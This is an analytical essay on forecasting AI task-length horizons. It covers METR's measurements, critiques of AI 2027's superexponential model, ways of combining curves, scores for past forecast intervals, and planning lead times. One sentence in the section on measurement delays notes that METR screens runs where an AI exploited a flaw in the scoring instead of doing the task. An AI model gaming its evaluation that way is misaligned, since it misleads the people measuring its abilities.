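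In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized the AI 2027 forecast in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. If the horizon first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The starting level doesn't affect this result, so even an AI that could do only nanosecond-long tasks would reach infinity on the same date. Titotal took this as a sign that the curve needed much better justification than it had. The 10% was also fixed, with no uncertainty range, although the forecast depends heavily on it.

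In the critique, titotal then fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data, each with three parameters. In one, each doubling took 8.4% less time than the last. The other, which titotal named "quadexp", accelerated more gently. The two fits were almost indistinguishable, yet by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal also drew six curves that could each be defended with a plausible argument, without endorsing any of them. The table gives the dates when these curves reach the two levels that AI 2027's forecasters had chosen as the threshold for a superhuman coder.

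| Assumption | 1.5-month tasks | 10-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's curve, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the pace of 2024–2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration ("quadexp") | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 10 hours | never | never |

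Even AI 2027's "exponential" option was superexponential in practice, because the model added a speed-up from AI research assistance to every curve. When projected backward, that speed-up implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated AI's contribution at only 3 to 30%.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepted part of the critique. The mismatch with 2022 came mainly from a bug, and fixing it moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder nine months later. All the corrections together moved the median under Eli Lifland's parameters from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. However, AI Futures Project now wanted to put more than 45% probability on superexponential growth. They gave two arguments for this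 and said they gave both more weight than the fit to past data.

One argument for a superexponential curve builds on a point Kwa and colleagues made. If an AI could do every task that human experts can, with at least 80% success, its success rate would not drop below 80% at any task length, so its 80% horizon would be infinite by definition. If such an AI ever arrives, the horizon will have gone from a few hours to infinity in a finite time, which no exponential can do.

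The other argument is that longer tasks depend more on skills that carry over from one long project to another. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialized knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, splitting up work and noticing mistakes. Later doublings should therefore need less progress than early ones. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that this has already begun for large software tasks with easily checked results, because an AI that can find and fix its own mistakes can keep going.

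titotal doubted that horizons would ever be infinite. METR grades AIs on whether they succeed, not on whether they do better than people, so a success rate that keeps falling with length gives a finite horizon even for an AI better than any person. The AI Futures Project replied that an AI allowed as much time as a person would probably stay above 80% at every length, but it couldn't exclude a finite, extremely large horizon. The argument also depends on what a horizon measures. The authors expect superexponential growth only when task length means human working time, and expect the Epoch index to grow linearly with the logarithm of effective computing power. This agrees with Lewis that the shape depends on the scale.

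In response to the nanosecond example, the authors said that a forecaster who lowers the starting level should also lengthen the first doubling. If doublings get easier as the AI gets better, a weaker AI is further back on the same curve, where doublings take longer. This is reasonable, but it makes the two inputs dependent on each other, whereas the original model treated them as separate.

The argument from infinite horizons shows that the curve must steepen at some point before an AI can match experts at everything. It doesn't establish when such an AI will arrive or where the steepening starts, and someone who expects a ceiling can reject its premise. Lifland guessed that the steepening starts somewhere between tasks of weeks and tasks of months. Lifland's ratings of the difficulty of different stretches implied that between hours and weeks, each doubling would take 7% less time than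 the one before, and between weeks and years, 30% less. Steepening that starts so late would hardly affect a forecast of when AI will handle 167-hour tasks, but it would dominate a forecast for tasks that take several years.

### Combining the curves

A forecaster who can't choose a curve can give each one a weight, meaning the probability that it is the right one. The variance of the crossing date then has two parts:

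total variance = Σ wᵢ × σᵢ² + Σ wᵢ × (μᵢ − μ)²

Here wᵢ is the weight of a curve, μᵢ its central date, σᵢ the standard deviation of the date if that curve is right, and μ the weighted average of the central dates. The sum on the left is the average variance within the curves. The sum on the right is the variance between the curves, which an interval calculated from a single curve leaves out.

The next table gives equal weight to the curves with doublings that are 10% shorter, equal and 10% longer. For simplicity, it uses the steady curve's error for each of the three.

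| Standard deviation of the date | Five doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From the doubling time | 69 days | 138 days |
| From the starting level | 70 days | 70 days |
| Both, within one curve | 98 days | 155 days |
| Between the curves | 108 days | 510 days |
| Total | 146 days | 533 days |

When the distance doubles, the error from the doubling time also doubles, but the spread between the curves grows almost fivefold. The spread accounts for a little over half of the total variance at five doublings and 92% at ten. Measuring today's pace more precisely would therefore help a forecast to 167 hours considerably but barely help one to 5,461 hours.

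Weighting the three curves equally overstates the uncertainty of someone who mostly believes in the exponential. With 80% of the weight on the exponential and 10% on each of the others, the spread between curves falls to 59 days at five doublings and 284 days at ten, which is still about twice the error from the doubling time at ten doublings.

A standard deviation also becomes a poor summary for forecasts that reach far ahead. The three curves' central dates are hundreds of days apart, so the combined distribution has separate peaks. For ten doublings, a range of two standard deviations either side of the mean would start at about a year, long before any of the curves reaches that point. If each curve has its own error, the middle 95% of the mixture runs from about 720 to 2,500 days.

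A curve with a ceiling below the target has no crossing date, so the variance formula can't be used, but percentiles still can. If a forecaster gives such a curve a weight of 20%, the overall median is the date by which the remaining curves have a 62.5% chance of reaching the target (0.5/0.8), and there is no 90th percentile. The forecast should then give the chance of never reaching the target separately, instead of leaving it out of the average.

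### What sets the weights

In Bayesian model averaging, the forecaster gives each curve a prior weight before looking at the data. They then multiply each weight by the probability of the data if that curve is right, averaged over the values its parameters might take, and rescale the results to add up to one. Averaging over parameter values penalizes curves flexible enough to fit almost any data.

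Stacking combines the curves without prior weights. The forecaster leaves out part of the data, predicts it with each curve, and chooses the weights that would have predicted it best. Stacking doesn't assume that one of the candidate curves is true, whereas Bayesian averaging does, and so tends to move all the weight to a single curve as data accumulate.

A short record gives neither method much information. Suppose the data are twice as probable on a superexponential curve as on an exponential. Someone who initially gave the superexponential a 45% chance would now give it 62%, and someone who gave it 10% would now give it 18%, so they would still disagree about as much as before. Stacking tests the curves on left-out models, but these usually have neighbors on both sides, where all the curves agree. Leaving out the newest models would test extrapolation better, but there are only a few of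 them.

If each doubling in the earlier example of 11 models over 2.7 years took 10% less time than the last, the pace would rise from about 2.0 doublings a year to 4.6, yet a test for curvature would detect the acceleration only about half the time. That calculation allows only for random scatter. Noise in the human times and a join between task collections can also bend the line, and nobody could tell from the fit whether a bend came from them or from real acceleration.

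The record contains no information about a bend that hasn't started yet or about a distant ceiling. For example, a curve could double every 131 days until it reaches 171 hours, after which each doubling takes 30% less time than the one before. It would be identical to the exponential up to that point, but would complete its tenth doubling after 909 days instead of 1,310 and become infinite 52 days later, in July 2028.

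The weights then come mostly from the prior. When *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, the estimate of that date hardly moved from the prior. In another of the post's examples, a reader puts half the weight on the quadratic, half on the power law and none on the exponential. The average date for reaching 50% success on 125-year tasks is then about March 2030, compared with July 2032 for the exponential. The past data don't provide strong evidence against those weights.

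METR made a similar point in January 2026 about the AI Futures Project's newer model. Changing only the factor by which each doubling gets easier or harder can move the model's date for the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data on that factor. The project's median for it was 0.92.

### The AI Futures Project's revision of November 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed mainly because of modeling choices. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the median for full automation of coding roughly three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 did. Most of the change came from a better treatment of how AI speeds up AI research, not from new measurements of the time horizon.

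The forecasts moved sharply earlier again in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. It defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Everyone in the group now thinks it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

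The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, which Lifland and colleagues converted into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Several simple extrapolations gave the following dates:

| What the extrapolation extends | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's judgment about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
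| Extra research productivity per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Productivity gains that researchers report | mid-2028 |

The dates fall within about a year of each other, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the methods rely on recent data from the same company. Most of the methods also leave out further speed-up from automation, and including it would make the dates earlier.

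The authors also used their full model, keeping its parameter distributions but discarding every simulated future that didn't match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. This is a simple form of Bayesian updating, since a curve gains weight in proportion to how often it produces what happened. The remaining simulations had a median date of February 2027. When the authors also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later, because growth between two known points is usually slower than growth that has to fit in before November.

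The new evidence changed the weights considerably, but it concerned the mechanism behind a superexponential curve rather than the fit to past horizons. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. The simulations that match the speed-up therefore come from the far end of the assumed distributions, and the new median depends on guesses about extreme parameter values. If the model missed the speed-up because its structure is wrong, selecting its most extreme runs doesn't correct the structure. The authors looked for the cause of the miss but reached no firm conclusion.

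The filter also treats METR's judgment as a precise number. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, its contribution is a factor of about 1.7 (2 to the power 0.8). METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 instead of a doubling, and the same calculation turns those into about 1.2 and 2.4. A forecaster who filtered on 1.2 would have had much less reason to abandon the August forecast.

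## How past intervals have fared

Daniel Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Project's model had assigned less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the group now includes in its forecasts. One surprise doesn't prove that the model's intervals were too narrow, because even a perfectly calibrated 95% interval misses one time in 20. To judge whether intervals are too narrow, a forecaster needs to compare several of them with the outcomes.

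### Coverage and the interval score

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the outcome, so for 80% intervals it should be close to 80%. Checking this takes many forecasts. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten independent 80% intervals has about a 12% chance that six or fewer will contain the outcome, so a result that low doesn't establish overconfidence.

Coverage alone also ignores width. A forecaster could get exactly 80% by giving eight intervals that run from now to the year 3000 and two that last a single day. The interval score prevents this by adding the width of the interval to a penalty for missing:

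score = (upper end − lower end) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside)

Lower scores are better. If α is the chance the forecaster gives of the outcome falling outside the interval, such as 0.2 for an 80% interval, each unit of distance outside adds 2/α to the score. That is ten for an 80% interval, five for a 60% interval and 40 for a 95% interval.

The factor 2/α rewards forecasters for reporting the interval they actually believe. Moving the upper end one day later always adds one day of width, but it removes 2/α days of penalty whenever the outcome falls later still. The move therefore improves the average score as long as the chance of such an outcome is above α/2. For an 80% interval, α/2 is 10%, so the forecaster gets the best average score by ending the interval at the point with a 10% chance of anything later, which is where it should end anyway.

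For time horizons, it makes sense to calculate the score in doublings, so that a forecast of 50 hours when the outcome is 100 counts as the same size of error as a forecast of 5 hours when the outcome is 10.

### Forecasting from past dates

In a rolling-origin test, the forecaster picks a past date (the origin), fits the trend using only the data available then, and compares the forecast with later measurements, then moves the origin forward and repeats the process. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts of technology costs worked this way. Nguyen and Fithian's test of success curves left out families of tasks rather than the newest AIs, so it shows how well a curve predicts unseen tasks, but not how well a trend predicts later years.

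A strict test must also use the data available when the forecast was made. METR's revised time horizons for 2025 models use tasks it adopted in January 2026, so refitting the 2025 trend to them uses information that forecasters didn't have in 2025.

METR's published figures allow a small, approximate version of the test. Each row of the table starts from a measured horizon and projects it forward using a doubling time that METR reported with that measurement or soon after. The entries are forecast errors, measured in doublings, and a plus sign means AI did better than the forecast.

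| Starting point | Doubling time | GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Frontier, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 59 minutes | 212 days | +0.4 | +1.0 | +2.0 | +2.4 |
| o3, 110 minutes | 207 days | −0.2 | +0.3 | +1.3 | +1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes | 131 days | | | +0.6 | +0.2 |

The outcomes are 137 minutes, 289 minutes, about 12 hours and about 40 hours. The last figure is the least precise. It comes from TH2 and represents the working week that Faisal reports for the newest models.

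Nine of the ten errors are positive. If each were an independent coin toss, a split at least that lopsided would happen about 2% of the time. But they are nowhere near independent, because Claude Opus 4.6's high measurement raises the errors in all three rows, and any speed-up during 2025 raises every later error in the first two. For n errors with an average correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent errors is roughly

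n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between errors, r, is 0.7, which is only a guess, ten errors carry about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. The table therefore provides closer to one piece of evidence than nine that the old pace was too slow.

### From o3 to Claude Opus 4.6

The second row contains the most quoted comparison. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of 110 minutes. If that had doubled every 207 days, it would have reached about five hours by early February 2026. METR then measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The old trend would not have reached 12 hours for another nine months.

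If the forecast includes only the uncertainty in the doubling time that Kwa and colleagues calculated, it runs from 4.3 to 6.3 hours, and the 12 hours measured for Claude Opus 4.6 is clearly outside it. However, that range describes the trend, not a measurement of one model. Adding the error in o3's horizon, the scatter between models (say 0.4 doublings) and the error in measuring Claude Opus 4.6 gives a standard deviation of about 0.8 doublings, if these sources of uncertainty are independent, and a 95% range of roughly 1.6 to 15 hours. That range contains 12 hours, but it is so wide that one model's result could hardly have refuted the old trend.

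The faster pace that Kwa and colleagues found for 2024 models, 143 days per doubling, would have given a forecast of 7.7 hours for February 2026, halving the error. Barry's rough correction for noisy human times lowers the outcome to 7 hours 38 minutes, which would remove the rest. The correction is too uncertain for such a close match to mean much, but the pace and the measurement can each explain a large part of the error.

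By November, the choice of doubling time made a larger difference. Starting from o3's level, a doubling time of 207 days gives a time horizon of 13 hours, and 143 days gives 31 hours. The fast end of METR's interval, 166 days, gives only 21 hours. The reported time horizon of a working week is nearly twice that.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the length of tasks on which AI agents would succeed half the time by the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, and the 20th to 80th percentiles ran from 15 to 40 hours. Less than two months later, in March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours, on tasks like METR's and if anyone could measure it.

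Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. Part of the case for the revision came from unusually well-specified projects outside METR's collection. Agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game, work that would take people weeks or months. Cotra thought AI agents already seemed to have horizons above 100 hours on such projects, but the forecast concerned the less precisely specified tasks in METR's collection.

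The January forecast looks better against measurements to November than it did in Cotra's own verdict. METR had measured about 40 hours by then, which is 0.7 doublings above the forecast's median and right at its 80th percentile. The March guess was more than one doubling above that measurement. It could still come true, since December isn't over and METR may yet measure newer models, but at 110 days per doubling, 40 hours would grow to only about 52 by 31 December.

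The score for Cotra's 60% interval from January depends on whether the outcome is 40 or 52 hours. The interval is 1.4 doublings wide, so an outcome of 40 hours gives a score of 1.4. An outcome of 52 hours is 0.38 doublings above the upper end, which adds a penalty of 1.9 and brings the score to 3.3. A wider interval of 12 to 80 hours would score 2.7 in both cases, which is better than Cotra's score if the outcome is above 48 hours and worse if it is between 15 and 48. METR's error in measuring a single frontier model has usually been larger than the difference between 40 and 52 hours, so this result is not a sound basis for ranking forecasters.

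The simple January 2026 forecast also did well over this period. It started from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes and assumed a doubling every 131 days, which gives 36 hours for 20 November 2026, with a range of 25 to 55 hours from METR's interval for the doubling time. METR's other two estimates would have done worse, since doubling every 196 days gives 19 hours and doubling every 89 days gives 89 hours. But nobody could have known in January that the middle estimate would do best, and the good result depends on treating TH2's hours as equivalent to the older collection's.

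### METR's interval for month-long tasks

Kwa and colleagues' interval for when the horizon will reach 167 hours looks too late, though it can't strictly have missed yet. It runs from mid-2028 to mid-2031 in their introduction, and ends a year earlier in their discussion. If the frontier stood at 40 hours on 20 November 2026, 167 hours was 2.1 doublings away. At the doubling time of about 110 days that Kinniment and colleagues estimate, the frontier would get there in early July 2027. Even at the old doubling time of 207 days, it would get there in January 2028.

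For the crossing date to fall inside the interval, each remaining doubling would have to take at least 286 days, slower than any of METR's estimates. If TH2 overstates the horizon and the true figure was 20 hours, each remaining doubling would have to take at least 192 days, a return to roughly the pace since 2019. That could happen if, for instance, growth in reinforcement learning slows, but this scenario requires both an overstated horizon and a slowdown.

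For a crossing in early July 2027, the interval from mid-2028 to mid-2031, treated as an 80% interval, would score about 13 years, with three for its width and a penalty of ten for starting a year too late. An interval from the start of 2027 to mid-2031 would be 50% wider but would score only 4.5 years, because it includes the crossing.

In 2025, METR had already calculated a date around mid-2027, close to the current estimate, by fitting the trend to only the newest models. The choice of which period to fit turned out to matter more than all the sources of uncertainty included in its calculated range.

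### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Other forecasters predicted scores on fixed benchmarks, and several of them overestimated the scores. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods. Some predicted a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or training compute. Others first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score.

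They tested the methods on 38 language models from a public leaderboard using an expanding window, in which they fit the earliest models, predicted the next ones, added those to the data and repeated. For their real forecasts, they used a two-step method that extends the trend in models' Elo ratings, which reflect how often people prefer one model's answers to another's, and then converts the ratings into benchmark scores with an S-shaped curve. The backtest gives only limited support for this use of the method, because the leaderboard's benchmarks consist mostly of questions to answer, while the forecasts concerned agents that write software, find security flaws and do machine-learning research.

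Pimpale and colleagues predicted that at the beginning of 2026, a simple agent would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified and the best agent would score 87%. They warned that the forecast might be too low because it left out recent gains from letting models reason for longer. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the best result of the year from a leading developer, so the forecast for the best agent was about six points too high.

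AI 2027 was further off on the same benchmark. In tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, one commenter noted in August 2025 that the scenario required a score of 85% by the end of that month, while the best score was 75%. Another pointed out that AI 2027's superexponential line reached four hours at the end of 2025, whereas GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon, published that November, was 27 minutes, about three doublings below the line.

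The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had taken a similar possibility seriously, though he did not forecast it. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he recalled reasonably compelling arguments that much more reinforcement learning and larger training runs might bring 50% horizons to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 137 minutes, 1.8 doublings short. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours less than six months later, so the eight-hour figure was far too high for August 2025 but only modestly early.

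Cotra's other predictions for 2026 come closer to a set of separate tests, because they cover five different fields. For each, Cotra chose an easier milestone with about an 80% chance of being reached by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If those probabilities were right, about five of the ten should come true. On the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra scored them as of 13 August:

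| Field | Easier milestone (80%) | Harder milestone (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Games | reached: beat a Pokémon game | not reached |
| Logistics | unclear: organize a child's party | far from reached |
| Video | close: a coherent four-minute film | not reached |
| Game design | probably reached: a simple visual novel | not reached |
| Mathematics | reached: the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | ambiguous: a publishable paper from scratch |

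Two milestones were clearly reached and two more arguably so, with over four months to go. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than expected, most of all in mathematics. But a final count of five or six would be close to what the stated probabilities imply. In January, several people whose views Cotra respects had called the predictions somewhat too optimistic about AI. Cotra also notes that the choice of milestones is biased, because tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI.

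A forecast can also mislead about real work even when it is right about a benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data on real research inside OpenAI and Google. Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work, which would therefore be about 12 minutes.

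The conversion seems too generous. If 80% horizons are about five times shorter than 50% horizons, as Kwa and colleagues found, a 50% horizon of one working week corresponds to an 80% horizon of about eight hours, which would reduce the ratio from 133 to about 40. Naam discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may be impossible, which would also lower an 80% horizon. Still, a factor of 40 is more than five doublings, greater than any forecasting error in the METR series. METR's extrapolation concerned tasks like its own, so this gap doesn't count as a miss, but anyone who reads the crossing date as the date when AI can do month-long work in general could be wrong by far more than the interval suggests.

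### Where the errors came from

Time horizons grew from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a working week in November 2026. That is 5.3 doublings in 634 days, or one every 119 days. The first version of METR's 2025 forecast gave a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days for the doubling time. An unlucky estimate of a steady growth rate can't explain this error, so either the pace changed or the measurements exaggerate the growth.

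Most of the evidence suggests that AI progress has sped up. Greenblatt estimated doubling times of about 210 days for the long run, 185 for 2024 and 135 for 2025, before any of METR's newer task collections existed. Epoch AI also found acceleration on three other metrics, and errors in METR's task times can't explain that result. These metrics focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily apply reinforcement learning. Epoch AI saw no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that models attempt without external tools, but it had only a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed it.

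Measurement error matters more for single results than for the whole period. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models in January, the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals. This is a weak test of coverage, since most of the tasks were the same both times. The systematic error in human times that ErnestScribbler examined can't explain the extra growth, because it would shift the starting point and the outcome together. An error confined to the longest tasks would not cancel out, and those tasks determined the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and all later models.

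Past forecasts erred in both directions. Forecasters who relied on the pace since 2019 underestimated progress, while those who expected a sudden jump, or growth that sped up with every doubling, mostly overestimated it, at least for the dates they named. The pace METR measured since 2023 came closest, but anyone who recommends it now is choosing among several candidates after seeing the result. This record is a better reason to widen the interval around the recent trend than to always shift forecasts earlier.

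### Setting the width from past errors

The US National Hurricane Center uses its past errors to draw the cone on its forecast maps. For each forecast period, such as 12 hours or three days, it collects its errors in forecasting storm positions over the previous five years. It then draws a circle around the new forecast position, with a radius just large enough to include two-thirds of those errors. The cone encloses the circles. For the Atlantic in 2024, the radius grew from 26 nautical miles at 12 hours to 102 at three days and 220 at five.

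Basing intervals on past errors requires no formula for how errors build up, because the past errors already include any effects of misjudged pace, noisy instruments or factors missing from the model. The same procedure can use the errors in the rolling-origin table, ignoring their signs.

| Distance ahead | Past errors, in doublings | Contains at least two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 2–6 months | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | ± 0.4 |
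| 7–12 months | 0.2, 0.3, 1.0, 1.3, 2.0 | ± 1.3 |
| 19–21 months | 1.6, 2.4 | ± 2.4 |

Assuming steady growth, the earlier example with 11 models gave a standard error of about 0.5 doublings up to a year ahead and 0.6 at 20 months. About two-thirds of errors should fall within one standard error. The actual errors fit that for the first few months, but they were more than twice the standard error at around ten months and four times the standard error at 20 months. That last error, 2.4 doublings, means the forecast in hours was off by a factor of more than five.

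These widths are too rough to use as they are. Hurricane forecasters have hundreds of errors at each forecast distance, from many separate storms, while all ten errors here come from a single trend with one apparent speed-up. METR has also changed its tasks twice since its first forecast, so some of the errors mix results from two or three collections of tasks. And because that forecast dates from March 2025, errors three or four years ahead can't be measured yet. Forecasters can use older technologies to estimate how errors grow with distance, as Farmer and Lafond's results allow, if they are willing to assume that AI progress is about as steady.

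The cone is also centered on the official forecast, which suits errors that fall in both directions. When errors fall mostly on one side, moving the center to correct for them can make the next forecast worse. In January 2026, a forecaster could have seen that the forecasts in the first two rows of the table were too low by 1.0 and 0.3 doublings for Claude Opus 4.5, and raised the next forecast by the average. The forecast for November would have risen from 36 hours to 57, further from the reported 40, because the newer doubling time of 131 days already included the faster pace.

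## From a date interval to a usable lead time

A planner who has a well-calibrated date interval still has to decide when to start preparing. Preparation takes time, and measurements of the newest AI arrive late, so part of the interval has passed before anyone can act on it. What remains is the usable lead time:

usable lead time = (crossing date − start date) − measuring and publishing delay − response time

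The start date is the day the newest measured model came out, and the delay is the time from then until someone publishes the model's horizon. A planner who counts from the publication date has already excluded the delay and shouldn't subtract it again. If the result is negative, the response finishes after the crossing date.

### The January 2026 forecast as a deadline

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and METR published the 320-minute estimate on 29 January 2026, 66 days later. Suppose a government's response, such as drafting a safety rule and bringing it into force, takes 18 months, or 549 days. The central crossing date was 651 days after the release, so

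651 − 66 − 549 = 36 days

A government that started on the day of publication would finish 36 days before the central date, and one that started after 6 March 2026 would finish late.

The response will be in time only if the crossing happens more than 615 days after the release. With a standard deviation of 98 days, the chance of that is about 64%. It falls to 60% if the errors in the level and the slope are perfectly correlated. Both figures assume that the fit since 2023 is the right one.

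| Models included | Doubling time | Days to crossing | Usable lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 440 | −175 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 651 | 36 days |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 977 | 362 days |

The choice of fitting period therefore determines whether the response is a year early or almost six months late. If the three fits are equally likely and each has a standard deviation of 98 days, the response has a 56% chance of being in time.

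Later measurements suggest that the crossing will come in early July 2027, so a response that began on 29 January 2026 would finish about four weeks too late. The same response started in early December 2026 would finish in June 2028.

### Why the median is usually the wrong date to plan for

Finishing too early and finishing too late rarely cost the same. Suppose each day of finishing early costs a, for example in upkeep of safeguards that nobody needs yet, and each day of finishing late costs b. Let F be the probability that the crossing happens before the planned finish. Moving the finish one day later then saves a × (1 − F) on average and costs b × F. The best finish date is the one where these are equal, which gives

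F = a / (a + b)

The median is the right date only when a and b are equal. If being a day late is nine times as bad as being a day early, the planner should aim for the 10th percentile, and if it is 99 times as bad, for the 1st. An irreversible accident doesn't fit the formula exactly, because the harm doesn't depend on the number of days, but the planner should still aim for an early percentile.

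In the fit since 2023, the 10th percentile is 525 days after the release, in early May 2027. After the 66-day delay, that leaves 459 days, or 15 months, for the response. With equal weight on the three fits, the 10th percentile is 388 days after the release, in mid-December 2026, which leaves less than 11 months. An 18-month response would miss both dates even if it had started the day METR published its estimate.

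The early end is also the hardest part of the interval to estimate. It depends heavily on how much weight the fastest fit gets, and past forecasts have missed by more than their calculated errors. A planner who needs the 1st percentile relies mostly on assumptions about the shape of the distribution.

### Delays in measuring and publishing

Part of the delay comes from how METR measures a model. Its staff first try the model on a small set of tasks to choose software tools, then start roughly 1,000 runs on the main tasks. These should take about a day, but broken tasks and crashes often force restarts. Software and human reviewers then look for runs in which the AI exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

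The delay between a model's release and the publication of its horizon has varied. METR published o3's horizon on the day the model was released and Claude Opus 4.6's about two weeks after release. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, had no published horizon until 3 February 2026, 77 days later.

An early estimate can also be worse than a late one. METR first logged an estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, 25 days after the model's release. That estimate used the older tasks, which gave a time horizon of 289 minutes and a doubling time of 165 days, and so put the crossing 845 days after the release. A planner using those figures would have calculated 271 days to spare. Six weeks later, METR's new figures reduced that to 36 days.

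METR doesn't measure every model. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. One missing model makes little difference to a forecast based on a fitted line, but can matter a great deal to a planner who waits for a measured model to pass a threshold before acting.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend such thresholds, which they call triggers. One example is the arrival of an AI that can complete several-week software projects by itself, which would be a reason to revise plans that assume slow progress.

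In the lead-time formula, the 66-day delay and the 18-month response add up to 615 days, or 4.7 doublings at 131 days each. To leave that much time before a target of 167 hours, the trigger would have to be a horizon of about six and a half hours, barely above Claude Opus 4.5's. At 89 days per doubling, it would have to be 1.4 hours, which o3 had already passed in April 2025. A trigger of two working weeks, or 80 hours, comes only 139 days before the target at 131 days per doubling, which would leave 73 days after METR's delay. That may be enough time to revise a plan, as Sarma and colleagues intend, but not to carry out a long one.

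### Models that nobody outside has seen

METR's public record covers only released models. If a developer uses a model internally for 90 days before releasing it, the capability exists 90 days before the public crossing date. In the January 2026 forecast, that delay would turn a 36-day margin into a 54-day shortfall and reduce the chance of being in time from 64% to 29%. The 90 days are an assumption, since developers rarely publish how long they use models internally before release.

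Whether to subtract them depends on the danger. The relevant date for misuse by the public is the model's release. AI can start speeding up AI research earlier, when the developer's staff begin using the model.

Outsiders sometimes learn a little about internal models, as in the November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on redacted evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for people who saw all of it. Planners therefore received a judgment they could use, but no series of measurements to extrapolate.

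Sarma and colleagues want developers to track how much of their own research AI automates, using standardized formats that they could later share. They expect competition and fear of regulation to make individual companies reluctant, and they consider indirect estimates by outsiders far less reliable. They also warn that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. At 131 days per doubling, the horizon grows almost sevenfold between one yearly assessment and the next.

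### When the target itself is in doubt

A 50% horizon of 167 hours stands in for something that planners care about more, such as AI that can run a research project or carry out a cyberattack. The real threshold may correspond to a much longer or shorter horizon on METR's tasks. If it is f times longer, the horizon needs log₂(f) more doublings, and the crossing date moves by

shift = doubling time × log₂(f)

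At 131 days per doubling, a factor of ten shifts the date by 435 days, more than twice the ± 190 days from errors in the level and the slope. Several independent factors multiply together, so their shifts in days add up.

Reliability is one reason to choose a different target. Since 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, an 80% horizon of 167 hours would arrive 262 to 339 days after a 50% horizon of the same length. The factor varies by model. It was 5.5 for GPT-5, according to the METR figures that tdo quotes, but almost 11 in METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5.

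METR notes that when errors are costly and hard to detect, some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. With the typical slope of 0.6, METR's logistic curve puts the 98% horizon 6.5 doublings below the 50% horizon, which is a lag of 850 days. This is only a rough guide, because AIs fail easy tasks more often than the curve predicts. Measuring even a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, nearly all of them free of errors.

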